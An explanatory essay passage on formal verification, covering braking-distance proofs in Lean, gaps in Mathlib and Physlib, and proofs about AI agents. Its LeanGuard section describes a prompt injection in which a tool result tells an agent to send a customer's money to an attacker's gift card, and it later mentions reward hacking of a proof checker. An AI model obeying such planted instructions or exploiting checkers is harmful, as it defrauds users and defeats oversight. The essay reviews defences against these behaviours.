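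### Systems with longer records

Dafny and Verus take a different approach from Lean. Programmers write specifications beside their code, which is in Dafny's own language or, for Verus, in Rust, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. When the solver succeeds, verification takes very little effort. But users have to trust the solver, and de Moura, who created both Lean and the solver Z3, says small changes to the code can make such proofs fail. As Lean's creator he has an interest in the comparison, but the engineer who writes the ImperialViolet blog makes a similar complaint about F*. Lean is now competitive on speed. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier in Lean, used to be about three times slower than Dafny, but after moving to SymM it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks in preliminary tests. Projects can also use both approaches. Tegmark's foundation, for example, has versions of one cryptographic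 library in Verus and in Lean.

Isabelle and Rocq have much longer records in software verification than Lean. Researchers used Isabelle to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. They spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code, and needed over 20 lines of proof for each line of C. SymCrypt's proofs come to about 7.5 lines per line of Rust, or 14 counting all the Lean code. The comparison is rough because the seL4 proofs had to account for C's pointers, and it matters less now that AI writes most of the proofs.

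Rocq was used for CompCert, a verified C compiler, and for Fiat-Crypto, which supplies code to Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL. Firefox includes code verified in F*. Jasmin, a language whose compiler has a proof in Rocq, comes with tools that can also prove that code resists timing attacks. SymCrypt's Lean proofs don't cover timing attacks. Amazon, one of Lean's main backers, uses HOL Light, Isabelle and other tools to verify AWS-LC, the cryptographic library behind many of its services.

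## What the libraries lack for describing physical systems

The methods in the last section can verify the software that controls a car's brakes. A proof that the car will stop in time also needs a description of the car and the road.

Suppose a driver brakes 50 meters from a wall at 20 meters per second (72 km/h). If the car slows at a constant rate b, it stops after v²/(2b) meters, where v is its starting speed. With b = 5 m/s², that is 400/10, or 40 meters, so the car stops 10 meters short of the wall.

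### The braking theorem in Lean

The quickest way to put this into Lean is to define the stopping distance as `v ^ 2 / (2 * b)` and have Lean calculate that it equals 40. This proves nothing about cars, because the formula is already in the definition. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes a common failure of this kind, in which a theorem sounds like a physical law but its proof only unfolds a definition that contains the law. The definition would also give a car with no brakes a stopping distance of 0 meters, because in Lean any number divided by 0 is 0.

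A better version derives the formula from the motion:

```
theorem stopping_distance (x u : ℝ → ℝ) (v b T : ℝ)
    (hb : 0 < b) (hT : 0 ≤ T) (start : x 0 = 0 ∧ u 0 = v)
    (speed : ∀ t ∈ Icc 0 T, HasDerivWithinAt x (u t) (Icc 0 T) t)
    (brake : ∀ t ∈ Icc 0 T, HasDerivWithinAt u (-b) (Icc 0 T) t)
    (stop : u T = 0) :
    x T = v ^ 2 / (2 * b)
```

`x` and `u` give the car's position and speed at each moment, and `Icc 0 T` is the time interval from 0 to T. The hypothesis `speed` makes `u` the rate at which the position changes, `brake` makes the speed fall at the constant rate b, and `stop` puts the car at rest at time T.

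The proof is short. The quantity u² + 2bx changes at the rate 2u(−b) + 2bu, which is zero, so it stays constant. It equals v² at the start and 2b times the stopping distance at the end. Mathlib has everything the proof needs: real numbers, derivatives, and the theorem that a function with zero derivative on an interval is constant. *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover*, from 2024, had already derived the standard equations of motion in Lean, along with gas laws such as Boyle's.

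Now suppose the road is wet and b is only 3. The car needs 400/6, or about 67 meters, to stop, and hits the wall at 10 meters per second. The theorem is still true, and would have predicted the crash if somebody had entered 3 instead of 5, but it doesn't show which value is right.

Krippendorf and colleagues point out that in physics, a valid proof of the intended statement is not enough, because its assumptions also have to suit the system. On the wet road, the assumed value of b is wrong. The statement can also be narrower than its reader expects. This one covers only the motion after the brakes engage, so if the driver takes a second to react, the car travels another 20 meters and hits the wall even on a dry road.

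No mathematics was missing in any of these cases. More realistic models do need mathematics that Lean's libraries lack.

### Differential equations

The hypotheses `speed` and `brake` form an ordinary differential equation, a rule for how a system changes from moment to moment. The braking theorem assumes that some motion obeys the rule. For harder rules, somebody has to prove that such a motion exists.

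In 2021 Mathlib had no general theorem on the existence and uniqueness of solutions to ordinary differential equations, which its contributors attributed to priorities rather than any technical obstacle. Mathlib's *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs* now includes the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. Roughly, if the rule for how a system changes doesn't vary too sharply with the system's state, the theorem guarantees exactly one motion from each starting point, at least for a while. *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (Yin and Kudryashov, 2026) describes this work and a companion result, Grönwall's inequality, which limits how far apart two approximate solutions can drift.

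Grönwall's inequality applies to the dry and wet roads, but the result isn't very useful. If two motions start together, the gap between them after t seconds is at most

```
(ε / K) × (e^(K·t) − 1)
```

where ε is the difference between the two rules and K measures how strongly a rule depends on the current state. Here ε is 2 and K is 1, so after four seconds the positions differ by at most 107 meters. The true difference is 16 meters. A useful bound takes calculations tailored to the system, and Yin and Kudryashov's work contains no numerical methods. In February they were also still formalizing the theorem that the final state depends smoothly on the starting state. An older list of gaps, Kudryashov (2024), in *What's missing in Mathlib?*, included Peano's existence theorem, which covers rules that are merely continuous.

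Partial differential equations describe quantities that vary over space as well, such as the temperature inside a brake disc. Lean has much less for these. In *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4*, Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens (2026) used Claude to formalize a large class of steady-state problems in which the solution is zero at the edge of a region. They had to build their own Sobolev spaces, the function spaces that contain such solutions, because Mathlib's versions cover only the whole of space. Mathlib also lacks integration by parts with a boundary term, which relates what happens inside a region to what crosses its surface.

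Another Lean project had already built its own Sobolev spaces on bounded regions, which is the kind of duplication Mathlib's reviewers try to prevent.

### Randomness, control, switching, rounding and units

Other parts of applied mathematics are in varying condition:

- *Stochastic processes.* Braking rates vary, so an engineer may want to prove that a car stops within 50 meters 99.9% of the time. Mathlib has a substantial probability library. In 2025 Rémy Degenne and colleagues constructed Brownian motion, the basic model of continuous random movement, in a separate Lean project. Mathlib did not yet have the stochastic differential equations that describe motion under random disturbances. Other people are developing Lean libraries for mathematical finance, which relies on the same theory.
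- *Control theory.* A brake controller keeps adjusting the pressure in response to the car's measured speed. Engineers often prove such a system stable by finding a quantity that decreases along every possible motion. Mathlib has the calculus and matrices for this, but in 2025 it had no general library of control theory, and no large public Lean project seems to have taken on the task.
- *Switching.* On the dry road the car stops after four seconds. If the braking equation continued to apply, the car would then roll backward and return to its starting point four seconds later, at 20 meters per second. A realistic model has to switch from braking to standing still. Systems that combine continuous motion with such switches are called hybrid systems. A Lean user can prove a theorem about each phase and join them by hand, but Mathlib seems to have no standard definition of a hybrid system.
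- *Floating-point arithmetic.* A computer can't store 66.666… exactly, so a theorem about real numbers doesn't directly cover a program that calculates the distance. The rounding error here is smaller than an atom, but errors can build up in long calculations. In 2025 Lean's kernel still treated floating-point operations as black boxes, whereas Rocq has had a library for reasoning about them, Flocq, for many years. A Lean project called SciLean explores how formal mathematics can guide the writing of numerical programs.
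- *Units.* The numbers in the braking theorem are bare real numbers. Someone who enters 72, the speed in kilometers per hour, gets a stopping distance of 518 meters. *Lean4Physics* (2025) introduces a system of units with its own algebra and derivatives, and a set of college physics problems for testing language models. Its library is called PhysLib, but it is separate from the better-known Physlib, whose contributors have been developing their own units.

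### Physlib and its marking of assumptions

Physlib is meant to do for physics what Mathlib does for mathematics. It began as HepLean, a library for high-energy physics, then became PhysLean, and took its present name after merging with a library for quantum information. It has seven maintainers, a quarter as many as Mathlib, and no organization like the Mathlib Initiative to pay for reviewing.

The project has three parts. The core library is organized by area of physics, has strict review and requires a physical explanation for every definition. PhyslibAlpha accepts large or AI-written contributions once they pass automatic checks and a reviewer has looked once to see that the content is mainstream physics, looks reasonable and is in the right place. The maintainers don't promise to repair PhyslibAlpha when it breaks. The third part, the quantum information code, still has its own conventions.

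An earlier list of PhysLean's contents includes the twin paradox from relativity, a model of electrons in solids, and Wick's theorem from quantum field theory. These subjects have little to do with tires and brakes, but the work has been useful to physicists. When Tooby-Smith, one of Physlib's maintainers, formalized a model with two Higgs fields, he found that a stability condition in a widely cited 2006 paper missed some edge cases.

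Physlib doesn't start from one set of axioms for all of physics. A contributor can start from whatever equations a calculation uses, and states the physical assumptions as hypotheses of a theorem or as conditions in a structure. The braking theorem follows this practice. Anyone who applies it to a real car has to supply `brake`, which makes the assumption hard to overlook. The alternative is to declare the assumption as an axiom:

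```
axiom dry_road : brakingRate = 5
```

Later theorems could then use the value 5 without mentioning it in their statements. If another file declared that `brakingRate` was 3, anyone who imported both could prove that 5 equals 3. Krippendorf and colleagues advise against physical axioms for this reason, and PhyslibAlpha's reviewers look out for them.

*Derivation of the Fine Structure Constant from First Princip* (MattScherf, 2025), posted on Lean's Zulip in October 2025, is an extreme case. It announces a machine-checked derivation of the constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism from twelve axioms, among them "timelessness" and "indivisibility." Even if every step is valid, the derivation shows only that the number follows from the axioms. Physicists already knew the constant's value from measurement, so matching it is weak evidence for axioms chosen afterward.

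### Epsilon Eridani

Epsilon Eridani applies Tau Ceti's method to physics. AI writes and reviews the code, and people write the roadmaps and the review rubrics. Epsilon Eridani builds on Mathlib, Physlib and Tau Ceti, according to the *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. In late November 2026, Reservoir's *Physlib* page listed only two packages that use Physlib, one of them Epsilon Eridani, so few other projects have tested Physlib's definitions by building on them.

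The library is hosted by the GitHub account eic, which belongs to the software group for the Electron-Ion Collider, a particle accelerator planned at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The account also hosts EPIC Collaboration's *DD4hep Geometry Description of the EPIC Experiment*. The library is therefore probably related to the work in *Digitalizing DIS in Lean 4*, which Deconinck (2026) presented in July. His summary covers the scattering of electrons off protons and the functions that connect the theory to measurements, but it doesn't name the library.

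Deconinck calls the result an "un-hallucinable mathematical guardrail" for AI agents and says their findings would be mathematically guaranteed to respect physical laws. This claim is too strong, because some of the functions, such as those that describe how the particles inside a proton share its momentum, come from fitting experimental data. They play the same role as b in the braking theorem, and Lean can't check whether they match nature. Since AI does both the writing and the reviewing, people can require clear labels for such inputs in the library mainly through the roadmaps and rubrics.

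### Tools built for moving systems

KeYmaera X, a prover that André Platzer's group developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is designed for hybrid systems. The user describes the motion and the switches as a small program, then states what must hold however the program runs. The braking claim looks roughly like this:

```
v >= 0 & b > 0 & x + v^2/(2*b) <= wall
  -> [{x' = v, v' = -b & v >= 0}] x <= wall
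```

The first line assumes that the car has enough room to stop. The second states that the car never passes the wall, however long the motion in braces continues. The condition `v >= 0` inside the braces ends the motion before the car can roll backward. KeYmaera X can prove the claim without solving the equation, because x + v²/(2b) never changes. The Lean proof uses the same idea but has to spell out the intervals and derivatives.

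Isabelle is also ahead of Lean in numerical work on differential equations. Its library *Ordinary Differential Equations* (Immler 2026) includes algorithms that calculate regions guaranteed to contain the solution. For example, if b could be anything from 3 to 5, the car would have traveled between 30 and 34 meters after two seconds, which is much more useful than a bound of 107 meters. Jonathan Julián Huerta y Munive has also built tools in Isabelle for verifying hybrid systems. Lean's theorems also cover infinite-dimensional spaces, but describing the car doesn't require that generality.

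Neither tool can determine whether the road is wet. ModelPlex, a partial remedy in KeYmaera X, generates a monitor that checks whether the real system is behaving like the model. After half a second of braking, the car should have slowed to 17.5 meters per second, but on the wet road it is still moving at 18.5. The monitor can detect the difference, but by then the car is about 40 meters from the wall and needs 57 to stop. A warning helps only if it comes while the car still has a safe option. If the car had started braking at 17 meters per second, it would have stopped in 48 meters even on the wet road.

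### What cheap formalization can supply

Much of the missing mathematics is in textbooks, and AI has become good at turning textbooks into Lean. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens largely followed a standard textbook. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that AI can also formalize difficult arguments about fluid equations. The shortage of theorems will probably shrink quickly, at least in areas where somebody writes a roadmap or pays for the work.

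Good definitions will probably take longer, as they have in pure mathematics. Krippendorf and colleagues say the hardest part of formalizing physics is often working out what to formalize. Physics papers mix assumptions, approximations and calculations, and often leave out the conditions under which an approximation holds.

The elliptic equations project shows how a wrong statement can survive. Its regularity estimates were supposed to provide one constant that worked for every solution. The Lean versions instead allowed a different constant for each solution, which made them almost meaningless. The same mistake is easy to see with cars:

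- For every car, there is a distance within which it stops.
- There is a distance within which every car stops.

Only the second claim helps someone decide where to put a wall. The weaker estimates compiled with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, and a human review caught the problem.

No proof can produce the value of the braking rate b, which has to be measured. An AI system can look up typical braking rates on wet asphalt, but those come from other people's tests on other roads. Mathematics can determine what needs measuring. To stop within 50 meters from 20 meters per second, the car needs b to be at least 4. If a sensor estimates b to within 0.5, a reading of 4.5 or more is enough, and Lean can check that reasoning as well. The 0.5 figure still has to come from testing the sensor, and it may not hold once the sensor is old or covered in mud.

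## What can be stated and proved about AI systems

The braking theorem needed a few equations and one measured number. A theorem about an AI system can need less than that or vastly more, depending on which part of the system it covers. From easiest to hardest, someone might want to prove that:

1. an AI's output, such as a proof or a program, is correct
2. an agent takes only the actions that its owner permits
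3. the numbers a neural network calculates stay within certain limits
4. the system behaves well in open situations, for example by never deceiving its users.

### Proofs and programs

Most uses of Lean in AI, from olympiad problems to lean-zip and SymCrypt, involve formal statements that are not about the AI that did the work. The statement is the theorem itself for a mathematical result, and for a program it has the form "for every input, the output meets the specification."

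The guarantee covers only what the kernel checked, so a model that writes a flawless proof can still give somebody dangerous medical advice.

### Permitted actions

An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like issue a refund or change a flight. A tool call has a fixed format, so a formal rule can refer to it, and a separate program can check it before anything happens. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe such a program, written in Lean. It decides as follows:

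```
allow the call  ⇔  at least one permit covers it
                   and it meets every requirement that applies
                   and no prohibition applies
                   and no error occurred during the check
```

Because of the last condition, missing or garbled data leads to a refusal. Rules can also refer to the past, for instance by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it.

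In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item, but a tool returns text with a planted instruction to put the price difference on an attacker's gift card. An unguarded agent follows the instruction without asking the customer. LeanGuard blocks the tool call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the account. The agent then asks the customer, and LeanGuard allows the corrected call.

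With simpler names, the main theorem is roughly:

```
theorem admission_sound (P : Policy) (c : Context) :
    decision P c = allow → Satisfies P c
```

The context `c` contains the proposed call, the current data and the history. The theorem covers every policy and every call, whichever model made the call. The kernel checks the proof once, when someone builds the policy, so each call needs only a quick calculation.

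Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five fairly small models on simulated customer service. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in about 2% of conversations. With it they made none, but this follows from the design and mainly confirms that the software works. A more informative test used another language model to judge whether the agents had broken the original written rules. The share of conversations judged to contain a violation fell from 9.7% to 6.5% when LeanGuard explained its refusals, though the judge made mistakes. The agents completed 70.9% of their tasks with the guard and 72.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

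On a second benchmark, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attempts to trick the agent from 57.9% to 5.9%. But it allowed agents only to read data, and their success at legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part, where legitimate tasks rarely involved changing anything, success stayed at about 75% while successful attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well a policy could separate harmful changes from useful ones.

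Lean can also search for an acceptable alternative to a refused call. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, Lean could lower a request for 70 units to 40. When the researchers replayed the refused calls, Lean found a change and proved it acceptable for 88 of the 252 that had failed because of a wrong value, typically in about two milliseconds.

Some attacks do their harm through the agent's written reply and don't need a tool. In customer service and travel, these attacks still worked 30.2% of the time with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it. Some medical attacks, such as persuading the agent to ignore a patient's allergies, could also succeed this way.

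Sankar and colleagues mention two other projects that use Lean for agents. The Lean-Agent Protocol checks the proposed actions of financial agents, and *Lean4Agent* (2026) formalizes agents' workflows, checks them, and revises them based on the results. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, uses another tool, the solver Z3, for the similar task of reasoning about changes to an agent's permissions.

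*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses Dafny to verify PocketFlow, a small program for running agents. The proof assumes that the AI may choose any available action at any time. It shows that the surrounding software still lets the agent read files only in one folder, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. A more capable model can't get around these limits by choosing cleverer actions, because the proof covers every choice. It might get around them by reaching the computer some other way, and the limits would offer little protection if the approved tools included an unrestricted command line.

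The specification can also fail without anyone noticing. Moon and Varshney had AI write theirs, and in one experiment the AI left a field empty, so a safety rule about the field's contents was trivially true. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic tests designed to catch bad ones.

### Local robustness and a single neuron

A neural network is a long calculation, so a theorem can also be about its numbers. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input within ε of x. For an image, this means that the label stays the same as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than ε. In Lean:

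```
def LocallyRobust (label : (Fin n → ℝ) → L) (x : Fin n → ℝ) (ε : ℝ) :=
  ∀ y, (∀ i, |y i - x i| ≤ ε) → label y = label x
```

The smallest example is a single neuron that doubles its input, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose the label is "yes" whenever the result is above 0.5. For inputs between 0.9 and 1.1:

```
0.9  ≤  x             ≤  1.1
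1.8  ≤  2x            ≤  2.2
0.8  ≤  2x − 1        ≤  1.2
0.8  ≤  ReLU(2x − 1)  ≤  1.2
```

ReLU changes nothing here because the numbers are positive. The result is always above 0.5, so the neuron is robust at x = 1 with ε = 0.1. These four lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do. Any ε below 0.25 would also work, because the result doesn't fall to 0.5 until x reaches 0.75.

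### Billions of parameters and rounded numbers

This method, called interval bound propagation, can in principle handle a network of any size, but its bounds tend to get looser with every layer. Suppose a second neuron does the same calculation and the network subtracts one result from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two results as independent and puts the difference anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4. Better methods track how each neuron depends on the input and would give 0 here.

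An exact method can split the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU replaces its input with 0. If 100 neurons could each be in either state, there may be 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. A model with billions of parameters can have far more such neurons.

Deciding what to prove is also harder for language models. Making a pixel slightly brighter shouldn't change a picture's label, but a small edit to a question, such as adding the word "not", should often change the answer.

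Computers also round their numbers, so the order of a calculation can matter. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000  =  0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
```

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks, don't always add numbers in the same order, so their rounding errors can vary. The single neuron has a margin of at least 0.3, so rounding can't change its label. A network with a much smaller margin could be proved robust in real-number arithmetic and still fail on an actual computer. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used rounding errors to refute claims of robustness.

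### Neural networks in Lean

TorchLean is a library for defining, training and verifying neural networks in Lean. Some of its theorems apply to networks of any size. One is about backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how much each parameter contributed to an error. It shows that the algorithm calculates the correct derivatives for any network built from supported operations, if each operation's derivative rule is correct. This is useful for training, but it doesn't show what the trained network will do.

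Results about particular trained networks are on a much smaller scale. One network, which reads handwritten digits from 8-by-8-pixel images, has 64 inputs, 10 outputs and 650 parameters. It labeled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and a checker in Lean certified 318 of the 360 as robust with ε = 0.02. On 30 robustness problems for larger digit-reading networks, the checker confirmed 6, while an outside tool found bounds good enough for 13. A model with a billion parameters would be about 1.5 million times as large as the 650-parameter network.

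Exact arithmetic is also slow. TorchLean defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit so that Lean's kernel can check proofs about it, which the kernel can't do for Lean's built-in floating-point numbers. In a test on a neural controller, one stage took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with this definition, roughly 80,000 times as long. The researchers used the fast built-in numbers for the 30 robustness problems, so those results are weaker than kernel-checked theorems.

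Lean's kernel doesn't check code that runs on GPUs either, and TorchLean assumes that this code agrees with the formal definitions. According to Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, the start-up SF-Tensor is formalizing PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's GPUs, in Lean so that it can prove GPU programs correct.

HopfieldNet, a Lean project separate from TorchLean, formalizes Hopfield networks, which are a simple model of memory. Isabelle has had tools for importing and verifying neural networks since at least 2023.

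Robustness is a narrow property, however large the network. A network that labels every image a 7 is perfectly robust.

### Conduct in open situations

A theorem that a model never deceives anyone might look like this:

```
theorem never_deceives (s : Situation) (r : Reply)
    (h : CanProduce model s r) : ¬ Deceives s r
```

Nobody seems to have proved, in Lean or any other system, that a real language model does not deceive. Even stating the theorem is difficult, because there is no agreed definition of `Deceives`. Defining it as `False` would make the theorem trivially true of every model.

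*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) precisely defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. This is different from never deceiving anyone. A car dealer's chatbot that repeats a forged service record makes a false claim without meaning to mislead. If it tells a buyer "I have no record of an accident" without having looked for one, the claim is true but misleading.

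A better definition might be that the system gives a reply in order to make the user believe something that the system takes to be false. To use that definition in a theorem, someone would have to describe:

- what the user already believes, and how the user will understand the reply
- what the system takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve, in terms of the billions of numbers inside it
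- the facts that the reply is about.

"Causes no harm" needs even more, because a model of the world would have to predict what people do with the reply and what would have happened without it. A normal dose of a medicine can hurt a patient who never mentioned their kidney disease, and a warning about side effects can lead someone to stop taking a drug they need. People also disagree about whose interests count, how far ahead to look and how much risk is acceptable, and adding more mathematics to the library won't settle these disagreements.

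Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, under their definitions, a system that people can assume is safe can't always match human ability. A Gödel-style sentence shows how this can happen: "This system will never assert this sentence." If the system asserted it, the sentence would be false, so a safe system never does. That makes the sentence true, and a person who trusts the system can work this out and say so, but the system can't. Few users would need this ability, but the example shows that precise, reasonable-sounding requirements can conflict.

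### The case for guarantees

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argues that mathematical proof is the only path to safe and controllable artificial general intelligence. They reason that an AI's calculations endanger people only if they lead to harmful actions. Formal rules could limit those actions, and people could require even an AI that nobody understands to prove that a proposed action is safe.

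The argument's main strength is that people could in principle check a safety proof without understanding how the AI found it, as with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This would hold even if the AI were far more capable than they are. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected AI to make such proofs increasingly routine.

In 2024 a larger group that included both of them set out a general version of the idea, called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

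- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For a computer that controls a car's brakes, the world model could be the equations of motion with a braking rate anywhere between 3 and 5. The specification could be that the car never passes the wall, and the verifier could be a prover such as KeYmaera X. The guarantee can also be a probability, such as a 99.9% chance of stopping in time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among its priorities but notes that world models are still hard to build.

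### Objections and replies

Critics point out that a proof applies only to the world model. Engineers can measure how a car brakes, but the most serious threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which are harder to model. One proposal is to allow a DNA synthesis machine to make only sequences that are provably harmless. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even with a perfect theory of biology, the proof would need data about the people at risk. Someone would also have to establish that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, which could mean inspecting it down to its circuits.

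Defenders reply that nobody has to verify every existing system, because engineers can design new ones with proof in mind. Rust's ownership rules, for example, made SymCrypt's proofs much easier. In a passage that Downes quotes, Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend starting with clearly specified problems, such as cybersecurity and privacy, before requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct." This is sensible advice, but it leaves much of the original problem unsolved, since an AI that can't break into a computer may still be able to talk an employee into giving it access.

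*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) extends this idea by proposing that people have a powerful network write an ordinary program with a proof, then run that program instead of putting the network in charge. In November 2025 Tegmark reported that AI succeeded at such tasks 82% of the time in Dafny and 27% in Lean. Those figures predate the models that now complete difficult SymCrypt proofs in a single session.

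This would replace a problem about a network's conduct with a much easier one about its output. But it works only for knowledge that someone can write as a program with a clear specification. In the Singapore document's example, a physicist can write a program for steering a rocket but not for how they recognize their mother. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to convert a larger share of their knowledge into programs. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other safety work, partly because developers who gave up general-purpose AI in favor of it would be uncompetitive.

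*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, because some cases are too complex for it. A guard like LeanGuard can refuse whatever it can't approve, so this limit leads to unnecessary refusals rather than unsafe actions. However, people may switch the guard off if it refuses too often.

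Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce, but their critics have so far been right that models and specifications would be harder. Moon and Varshney claim guarantees that hold however capable the AI becomes, but these guarantees cover only actions and explicitly exclude honesty and manipulation. The claim that proof is the *only* path to safe AI seems too strong, because nobody can yet write down what to prove for much of what people worry about.

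### The kernel as safety infrastructure

De Moura calls the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety on a slide titled "The Kernel as AI Safety Infrastructure" in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. The slide leads into Comparator, so he apparently has mainly AI-written proofs in mind. In slides from later the same month, he concludes that people need Lean "to verify the math and code AI produces." His description is accurate for AI output, and the summer's kernel bugs show that soundness is a practical concern.

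In an interview, Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura says that people need to trust only the kernel to trust a result proved in Lean. This is only partly accurate for agents' actions. It applies to the theorem about LeanGuard, but trusting the running guard also requires trusting Lean's compiler, which produces the program that approves or refuses each call. The program also needs a good policy, accurate data and control over every tool that matters.

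Lean's kernel could check a proof that a neural network is robust, but the existing results concern tiny networks, and some rely on arithmetic done outside the kernel. There is no agreed formal statement of honesty or harmlessness in open situations for the kernel to check.

The kernel could still affect a model's behavior through training. A model that earns rewards by exploiting a bug in the checker might take similar shortcuts in other tasks. A sound kernel removes one such opportunity, but developers still have to test how the model behaves on tasks without a proof checker.
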